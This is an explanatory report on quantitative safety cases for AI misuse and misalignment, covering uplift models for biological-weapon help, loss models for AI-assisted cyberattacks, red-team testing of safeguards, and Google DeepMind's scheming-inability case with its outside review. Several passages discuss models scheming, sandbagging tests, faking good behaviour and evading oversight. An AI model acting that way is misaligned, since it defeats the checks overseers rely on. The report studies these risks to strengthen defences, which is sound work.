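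Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 directs the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average for all drivers. It lets the transport secretary decide which vehicles to authorise. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the American average, a company would need about 545 million death-free miles to show that its cars were as safe as those drivers. But the death rate for careful drivers is unknown because nobody records how many miles they drive. A regulator would have to rely on tests of how a car handles particular situations, such as Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver.

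## An AI assistant that could aid large-scale harm: calculating risk after safeguards

Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The developer of an AI assistant that might help someone make a biological weapon has no comparable data, because terrorist attacks with these weapons have been rare and have had few victims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could still calculate the risk. The developer estimates how often attackers would succeed with and without the assistant, then tests how much its safeguards would delay them.

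The method was meant to connect tests of safeguards with decisions about release, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Some of the institute's staff co-wrote the paper, and the institute calls the method one of several possible paths.

### The claim and its scope

The developer claims that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise expected large-scale harm by more than a threshold T, which can be measured in deaths per year or in money. The developer sets T by converting a verbal risk level in its safety framework, such as "high", into a number. The paper does not specify a value for T.

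The developer cannot make an inability argument, because its own tests have shown that the assistant would give attackers real help if it answered every request. It therefore relies on safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters both requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report weaknesses and updates the safeguards every day.

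The calculation covers novices, meaning individuals with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### From time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation an uplift model. Its common unit is time, and its inputs are how long attackers persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much of that time the safeguards use up.

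Experts on the threat estimate how long people would be willing to spend on an attempt to cause harm. Most might give up after a few weeks, while a few might carry on for a year. The experts also estimate the number of attempts per year and the average harm from a successful one.

The experts then draw two curves for the probability of success after a given time. One assumes that no assistant is available, and the other assumes an assistant without safeguards. For the second curve, they can use the results of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

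The developer runs an experiment to measure the time lost to safeguards. It pays a group of testers, known as a red team, to seek answers to a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a real attempt. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer. The developer then plots a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered in a given time. Bans would interrupt the experiment, so testers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate group of testers determines the size of the penalty.

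The safeguards in this model reduce risk only by delaying people. Suppose a novice needs one month to get a set of answers from the unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add another month. The probability of success that the novice would have had after one month now comes after two, by which time many people have given up. In symbols:

p_safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number that a novice makes per month without safeguards, and E(r) is the time lost in getting r requests answered. If the safeguards waste enough time, this formula gives a lower chance of success with the assistant than without one. Real attackers would then stop using it, so a careful developer would use the chance of success without an assistant instead.

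The model calculates risk in the same way for all three situations:

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average probability of success

The average weights each duration by its share of attempts. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would make that risk as high as the risk before safeguards.

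Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

- Attempts of less than two weeks never succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or in what order.
- Novices have a fixed number of requests to make each day and gain nothing from more.

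They concede that some of these are false, but think a developer can choose its figures so that the errors overstate the risk.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Novices make 100 attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people on average.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
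| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **75** | **345** | **110** |
| **Uplift** | | | **270** | **35** |

The expected deaths with safeguards are:

100 × 1,000 × (0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.012) = 110

The last column is roughly what the model would produce if safeguards took up half the time in every attempt. Someone who persists for three months would then get only a month and a half of useful help. Linear interpolation between the one-month and three-month figures for unprotected AI gives that person a 0.2% chance of success.

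Suppose the threshold T is 50 deaths a year. Without safeguards, the assistant would add 270 deaths a year, so the developer could not release it. The safeguards lower that number to 35, which is below T, so the developer can deploy the assistant with them in place.

This result holds only if T limits the increase in risk. Clymer and colleagues word their top claim both as not *increasing* risk above T and as not *posing* risk above T. A reader could take the second wording to mean total risk, which is 110 and would exceed the limit. Their model calculates the increase, but a real safety case would have to settle the wording before anyone saw the results.

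The margin is also small. Only five attempts a year continue for 12 months, but they account for 60 of the 110 expected deaths. The decision changes if their chance of success with safeguards reaches 1.5% instead of the estimated 1.2%. At 1.6%, the total rises to 130 and the uplift to 55, so the developer should not deploy.

### The argument in order

The developer needs more than this calculation, because the figures have to apply to the real assistant and remain valid after release. Clymer and colleagues arrange the argument as follows, with C0 as the top claim:

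- **C0.** The assistant does not increase the risk by more than T.
- **C1.** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- **C2.** If the safeguards and company policies stay in place, the risk from that route stays below T.
  - **C2.1.** The developer will correct a problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards T.
  - **C2.2.** Its tests give a cautious estimate of what the risk could be one month ahead.
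  - **C2.3.** That estimate is below T.
- **C3.** The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the detail supports C2.2. The test requests have to be representative, and the safeguards in the test can't be stronger than those users face. The model has to behave the same in tests as in use. The testers have to be more capable than the average novice and at least as well equipped. They also need a reason to try hard, so the developer pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

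A reviewer can easily check some of this evidence, such as the testers' contracts. But the evidence listed for C1, the choice of requests, and every assumption and parameter in the uplift model is expert assessment, so a reviewer who disagrees has no measurements to check the experts' judgment against.

C3 also has little support, only the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. An outsider who stole the model could run it without the safeguards. Anthropic assesses that danger separately in its February 2026 risk report.

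### Keeping the decision under review

Safeguards can get weaker after release, because far more people look for gaps in them and some share what they find. The developer therefore follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the assistant's capabilities and safeguards, and deploys only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. While the assistant is in use, testers keep looking for weaknesses, with time and resources to match those of real attackers. The developer puts each new result into the uplift model.
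3. If the model predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer strengthens the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

The developer therefore acts on a forecast instead of waiting for an attack. Waiting would be a very poor method in the worked example because, even if the safeguards did nothing, the expected number of successful attacks would be only 0.345 a year, and the chance of a year without one would be about 71%.

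To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and those partway through an attempt when the safeguards fail then progress at the unprotected rate. With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T, so a developer that acted within one month would act soon enough.

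### Expert guesses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to collect the estimates such models need from experts. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This procedure reduces overconfidence, but the experts may still know too little to give a useful answer.

A 2025 trial was a rare chance to check such guesses. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models, a few of which had no biological safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

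Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast of 77 forecasters for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, although they knew the laboratory work best. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 16%.

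These errors overstated the risk, which is safer than understating it. But the worked example has room for an error of only a quarter in the success rate of the longest attempts, and the forecasters were wrong by a factor of five about the same kind of quantity. The trial also doesn't show that AI gives novices little help today, because it used models from the summer of 2025.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Among those who answered again after learning the results, the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose to 0.7%. Their estimates evidently depended largely on things the trial didn't measure, such as how many people would want to cause an outbreak.

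If the experts have underestimated the number of attempts equally with and without the assistant, the uplift in the worked example reaches 50 when there are 143 attempts instead of 100. A smaller increase is enough if the assistant itself encourages people to try. With 75 expected deaths in the baseline, 114 attempts using the protected assistant would exceed the limit. The uplift model excludes this second possibility by assuming a fixed number of attempts.

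The average harm per success is uncertain too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates losses from cyberattacks, warns that rare catastrophes can make up much of the expected harm. In the worked example, adding a 1-in-1,000 chance that a successful attack kills a million people would double the average to about 2,000 deaths and raise the uplift to 70.

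### Unrepresentative tests

The safeguard tests measure how long it takes to get answers, but a person with good answers may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that most studies have tested whether AI helps people plan an attack or write a protocol, and that carrying out a dangerous design is much harder than describing one. Experts who base the success curves on planning tests will probably set them too high for novices.

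Other gaps could make the estimate too low. An assistant may help with many routes to the same harm, and the test requests may not cover them all. Developers may also test with less dangerous substitutes, because the real requests would give testers hazardous information. The developers then have to show that the safeguards respond to both in the same way. In Anthropic's bounty programme, for instance, researchers test the filters on eight biological questions.

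Clymer and colleagues design the test to be cautious. Testers may choose the easiest requests in the set, while a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. The safeguard designers never see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

The claim that the model behaves normally during tests rests partly on a judgement that the models of early 2025 couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass. A developer would have to make that judgement again for each new model.

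Anthropic describes similar difficulties with its real models. In its February report, it said it was hard to estimate from strong test results how much a model would help someone through a complex project lasting months, partly because attackers' skills were uncertain and experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters.

### Skilled attackers

The calculation leaves out anyone with training or a large budget. This is justified only if C1 is true and the assistant can't add significant risk by helping such people. The claim becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

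A small number of skilled attackers could change the decision. Suppose two expert teams a year make an attempt, and the protected assistant raises each team's chance of success from 5% to 6%. That adds 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year, raising the uplift from 35 to 55. A test designed for novices might not detect this, because experts may need only a few answers and can recognise a wrong one.

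The developer could build a separate uplift model for skilled attackers, with its own success curves and a more capable group of testers. The developer would then have to add the two results and compare the total with T.

### One month to respond

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say the right length depends on how fast an attack could proceed. If failed safeguards would let someone cause mass harm within days, a month is too long.

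It is also too long in the worked example. One-month attempts never succeed against working safeguards but succeed 0.1% of the time with an unprotected assistant. Within a month of the safeguards failing completely, these attempts alone would add 70 expected deaths per year, raising the uplift from 35 to 105. The assistant passes the test before release but fails C2.3, which concerns the risk one month ahead. To complete its safety case, the developer would have to promise a much faster response.

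The simulation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after the safeguards fail, but news of the failure might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

Anthropic's experience suggests that developers may struggle to fix weaknesses in their safeguards by a deadline. By February 2026 it knew of no publicly available method that worked broadly against its newer biological filters, but fixing the weaknesses its testers found had taken longer than it had hoped. Like Clymer and colleagues, it expects a serious attempt by a non-expert to take months and require sustained help. It says it isn't sure of this, and it is less confident in its safeguards if a short exchange is enough.

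The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. A gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A safety case should therefore limit the total time from failure to fix, including the time taken to detect the failure.

### Whether a developer has published such an estimate

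No developer appears to have published estimates of expected deaths from biological misuse before and after its safeguards. Anthropic's February report describes the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

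The closest published estimate comes from Righetti, an outside researcher at the research organisation GovAI, and Anthropic cites it in a footnote. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the baseline at about 2,000 expected deaths a year from individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic. The figure would rise to about 14,000 if future AI systems passed certain thresholds for help with laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards. The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion, so a developer could compare them with a threshold set in deaths or dollars.

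Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 deaths for the baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 2,000 and 8,000. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti assumes that AI would lead more people to try, doubling the yearly rate of attempts among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

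In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. Taken at face value, the increase is at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Righetti's main figures don't include the effect of safeguards. In the worked example, safeguards removed 87% of the uplift. If real safeguards removed the same share of an uplift of 12,000 expected deaths a year, about 1,600 would remain. To get below a threshold of 50, they would have to remove 99.6%.

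More recent work on methods hasn't filled this gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same formula as the uplift model, multiplying attacks per year by the probability of success and the casualties per attack. For biology, it gives no values for attacks per year or casualties per attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that guidance on using risk estimates in safety cases was still underdeveloped.

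Developers are better placed than outsiders to estimate the effect of safeguards. Anthropic's bounty programme has had more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. If Anthropic recorded how long participants worked before they got an answer, it could estimate the time lost to safeguards, which Righetti could not measure from outside.

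## AI-assisted cyberattacks: estimating losses in money

Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, and security companies and police publish some figures on their costs. A developer can therefore state its safety objective for cyber risk in money, for example that a model must not raise expected losses by more than $20 million a year. In 2024, researchers who drafted a safety case for cyber risk thought such numbers were not yet reliable enough to use. In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors published loss models for nine kinds of attack but advised against basing decisions on the exact figures.

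### An argument without numbers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer claims that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it isn't good enough at hacking. The template splits this into claims about conventional attacks and novel attacks, which are unlike any seen before.

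For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the ones that require the least skill. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The model must not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a practice system.

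The developer also has to show that the exercises predict real ability and that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model. The template lists defeaters for both claims. Commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model performs badly on, and a state might have private data that would improve the model beyond anything the testers achieved.

A developer can't test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the developer offers evidence that it monitors threats, will revise the safety case if it finds a new threat, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places this evidence directly under the claim, with no argument connecting the two.

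The evidence shows that the developer would react to a new attack, but the claim is about how much risk the model poses. The safety case is missing an argument that the developer can react before the losses become unacceptable. If a new attack cost victims $3 million a day and the developer took 20 days to notice it and withdraw the model, the losses would reach $60 million. Goemans and colleagues list the danger that harm outpaces the response as a defeater, but they leave it to the developer to address.

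They stated the limit on risk in words because they thought a number would seem more precise than the tests could support. They also treated each claim as either true or false, and suggested that later researchers attach probabilities to the claims.

### Four factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the report on SaferAI's nine models, multiplies four factors:

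expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 36 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$20 million** | **$36 million** |

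The uplift is $16 million a year. The extra attempts alone would raise the loss to $24 million, and the higher success rate alone would raise it to $30 million. Together they multiply the loss by 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. SaferAI attributes an increase to each factor in proportion to the factor's logarithm, which here gives 31% to the extra attempts and 69% to the higher success rate.

With a limit of $20 million on the uplift, the developer could release this model. But if easier attacks attracted 30 more groups, the loss would be 230 × 6 × 3% × $1 million = $41.4 million, raising the uplift to $21.4 million, above the limit. SaferAI's models don't link the number of attackers to the success rate, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, acknowledges that more people would probably attempt attacks if they were more likely to succeed.

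### The baseline for ransomware

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs. The researchers started with possible combinations of attacker, target and method (560, according to the companion paper). They favoured attacks that were common in the past, and kept the realistic ones that AI seemed likely to help with.

The one baseline they published in full covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers steal and encrypt a company's data, then demand payment. Without AI, the estimated loss is:

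10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The damage consists of about $650,000 for repairs and lost business and an expected $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The criminals therefore receive about a fifth of the total loss.

The 6.4% is the product of each stage's probability of success, because the attackers have to complete every stage. Small improvements at each stage therefore compound. A five-stage attack succeeds 33% of the time if each stage has an 80% chance of success, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

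To check their model, the researchers scaled up its ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024. The figures are reasonably close, but the comparison tests only the ransom estimate, not the much larger estimate of recovery costs.

The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of twelve probabilities. The reviewer disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its figures.

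### Asking experts what AI changes

No dataset shows how a model's test score affects the success of real attacks, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts. For each factor, they named a test task and asked the experts to estimate the factor's value if that task were the hardest the AI could do. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses vulnerabilities found in real software.

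Of the 43 experts invited, nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks for each, then discuss them with the others and revise them. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and these disagreements grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

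The human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts. In the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

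A developer that used only simulated experts might therefore underestimate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method is circular, because an AI model estimates the danger of systems like itself.

### From test scores to a range of losses

The researchers ranked the test tasks by difficulty and assumed that an AI system can do every task up to a certain rank and none above it. Real systems sometimes fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. The best result they knew of on BountyBench was from a system that had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they placed the system at rank 14.

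This counts twelve unsolved tasks as solved and leaves out the three hardest tasks the system had solved. The omitted tasks could matter more, because attackers may need only one serious vulnerability.

Some links between tests and factors are also weak. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms because some of its tasks involve encryption, but they acknowledged that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, which is central to phishing.

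To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario were:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
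|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 95th percentile of estimated losses for the October 2025 models is about 200 times the 5th. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the most likely value would fall below it but the 95th percentile would exceed it. Whoever writes the safety case would therefore have to decide in advance which figure to compare with the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about risk thresholds may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to choose between safeguards.

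With the models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers in these two, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrowing a range lowers its mean if the original range included some very high values, so the fall may be partly an artefact of the method.

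### Rare, very large losses

The invented example assumes that every successful attack costs $1 million. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $2 billion. The average damage is then:

0.999 × $1 million + 0.001 × $2 billion ≈ $3 million

The expected loss rises to $60 million a year without AI and $108 million with it, so the uplift is $48 million instead of $16 million. Two-thirds of the expected loss now comes from an event that has about a 2% chance in a given year without AI. Recorded losses would be around $20 million in most years, so an analyst who used a short record would miss most of the risk.

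SaferAI's method is likely to underestimate risks of this kind, because experts estimate how uncertain they are about the average and not how bad the worst attacks could be. The researchers recommend modelling extreme losses separately, which would also let a developer set a limit on the probability of a very large loss. In the example, AI raises the yearly probability of at least one $2 billion attack from 2.0% to 3.5%.

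### When models solve every task

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. It then can't show which of those models is more dangerous. Suppose two models get full marks, but one raises the attackers' success rate to 3% and the other to 6%. With six attempts per group, the uplift is $16 million for the first model and $52 million for the second. A risk model based on that benchmark would estimate the same uplift for both.

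In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench. That score is more than a year old, and Jackson and colleagues report that saturation is a growing problem. Developers can add harder tasks, but experts then have to make new estimates, and estimating took up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. More realistic tests, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, would help more because experts would have to infer less from a score.

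### Safeguards and defensive benefits

SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This factor should apply to the uplift, not the whole loss, because criminals who can't use the AI can still attack without it. If half the groups in the invented example get access, the uplift is $8 million and the total loss is $28 million. Halving the original $36 million loss would give $18 million, as if the safeguards had also stopped attacks that don't involve AI.

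The models also leave out defenders' use of AI, because the researchers expected attackers to adopt it faster. A developer could include it by lowering the attackers' success rate. If companies used the same AI to find and fix weaknesses, and this cut the rate from 3% to 2.4%, the loss would be $28.8 million and the uplift $8.8 million. If the rate fell below about 1.7%, the AI would reduce total losses. The developer would need evidence that companies install the fixes, and small companies might do so much later than large ones.

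Jackson and colleagues also describe an approach that represents defences directly, in a network of causes and effects. But a standard network of this type can't contain loops, so it can't easily show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

AI's benefits to cyber defenders can be counted twice. Goemans and colleagues left benefits out of their safety case template because they assumed that whoever set the limit on acceptable risk had already allowed for them. If a regulator has raised that limit because AI helps defenders, the developer shouldn't also subtract the benefit from the estimated loss.

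### What money leaves out

Estimating losses in money lets analysts add them up across very different attacks and compare the total with the cost of safeguards. But the calculation treats all losses of $800,000 as equal, even though a loss of that size could ruin a small company but barely affect a bank. Cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm or kill people, for example by disrupting critical infrastructure. The safety standard that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* follows defines risk in terms of harm to people.

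A developer could convert deaths into money, but the result depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism implies about $8 million per death, so an attack that killed ten people would add about $80 million, more than the total loss in the invented example. A separate limit on deaths would avoid the conversion.

### What a safety case would have to add

Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, not a replacement for them. A safety case would have to set the limit, describe the particular AI system and its safeguards, and argue that the estimate covers enough of the risk. The nine scenarios are only a sample of possible attacks, so their total may be a lower bound, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

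Novel attacks are the hardest to include. If nobody carries out a type of attack today, its baseline is zero, and multiplying that by any uplift still gives zero. The developer would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch, or supply the argument about response times that was missing from the 2024 template.

The developer would also have to keep checking the estimate after release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when actual losses have not changed, which would be a reason to review the model's assumptions. A safety case could list such a mismatch in advance as a defeater.

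Smaller differences can be handled with Bayesian statistics, which combine an expert's estimate with new data. Suppose the experts' 3% success rate carries as much weight as 100 observed attempts, and monitoring then finds 12 successes in 300 attempts by groups using the AI:

(3 + 12) ÷ (100 + 300) = 3.75%

The uplift in the invented example rises to $25 million, above the $20 million limit, so the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. But this calculation needs reliable counts of failed attacks, which attackers rarely disclose and victims may not notice. Incident databases also seldom record whether the attackers used AI.

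## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 and its outside review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. The conclusion contains no probability, death toll or dollar amount, unlike the estimates for biological and cyber risk. Outside reviewers reported in April 2026 that the main claim was broader than the evidence supported. They also couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model.

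### The argument and the test results

Google DeepMind made an inability argument with two premises:

- A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. If severe harm requires both, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, whatever its goals are. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are harmless, which is much harder.

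The premise about stealth rests on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

The premise about Gemini's abilities is based on tests reported in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational-awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model was below its critical level, the point at which Google could no longer rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control. The argument only requires the model to lack either stealth or situational awareness, so it depends mainly on situational awareness, where the model did worse.

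The model failed all 50 trials on eight of the eleven situational-awareness challenges. Its true success rate on such a challenge could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts, and a model in daily use across a company would get far more attempts.

### Whether the case informed the release

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this breached the company's public commitments. The safety case came out in May, so outsiders couldn't have examined it before the launch. According to Google's model card, an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions after reviewing safety test results. The card cites the paper that contains the safety case, but for its stealth and situational-awareness tests.

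The case also concerns "internal deployment", meaning use by Google's own staff, and doesn't analyze what would change once the public had access. Even if the council read a draft, it would have needed a further argument to justify the public launch. In its later safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind still called its approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests the case was closer to research than to a condition for release.

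### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review by a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

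They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and examining safety cases. Authors first set out an argument in which each step follows logically from the claims below it. They then record every doubt as a defeater, which they must either refute or openly accept as a residual risk. The case is finished when nobody can think of new information that would change the decision.

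A defeater can challenge an argument's claim, its evidence, or the link between them. In the Gemini case, a new test on which the model showed situational awareness would directly contradict the claim. Signs that the model had sandbagged, or failed the tests on purpose, would undermine the evidence. If the model had tools and memory in daily use that it lacked in the tests, the results might be accurate but not support the claim.

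Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers also assess how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in a claim. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model lacks an ability, and a model without it would fail the tests 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence to about 99%. If a model with the ability would fail 75% of the time because it was hiding what it could do, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence to only about 92%.

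The reviewers made this comparison in words because they considered any numbers too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on Google DeepMind's tests of the abilities. They found weak support for the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use, partly because Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging.

### What the reviewers found

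The main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers harm from terrorists who misuse the model and engineers who trust a wrong answer, while the rest of the paper is about scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad wording, assuming oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. But the tests measured only stealth and situational awareness.

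Several terms in the claim had no definition:

- **Severe harm.** The paper gave no threshold, so the reviewers chose their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.
- **Internal deployment.** This could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Gmail.
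- **The model.** The reviewers listed eleven components of a realistic deployment, including memory, tools, monitoring and human overseers. By their account, the tests covered only the language model itself.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was trying to evade oversight. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

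Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample. Both incidents are relevant to Google DeepMind's case even though they were accidents and the case was about scheming. A scheming model could make a damaging change that looked like an honest mistake, and it would need little stealth if ordinary checks let the change through.

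Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters (reasons the safety argument might fail), but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers still praised Google DeepMind for being unusually explicit about the case's argument and weaknesses, and for making the tests public. They considered the gaps typical of the field.

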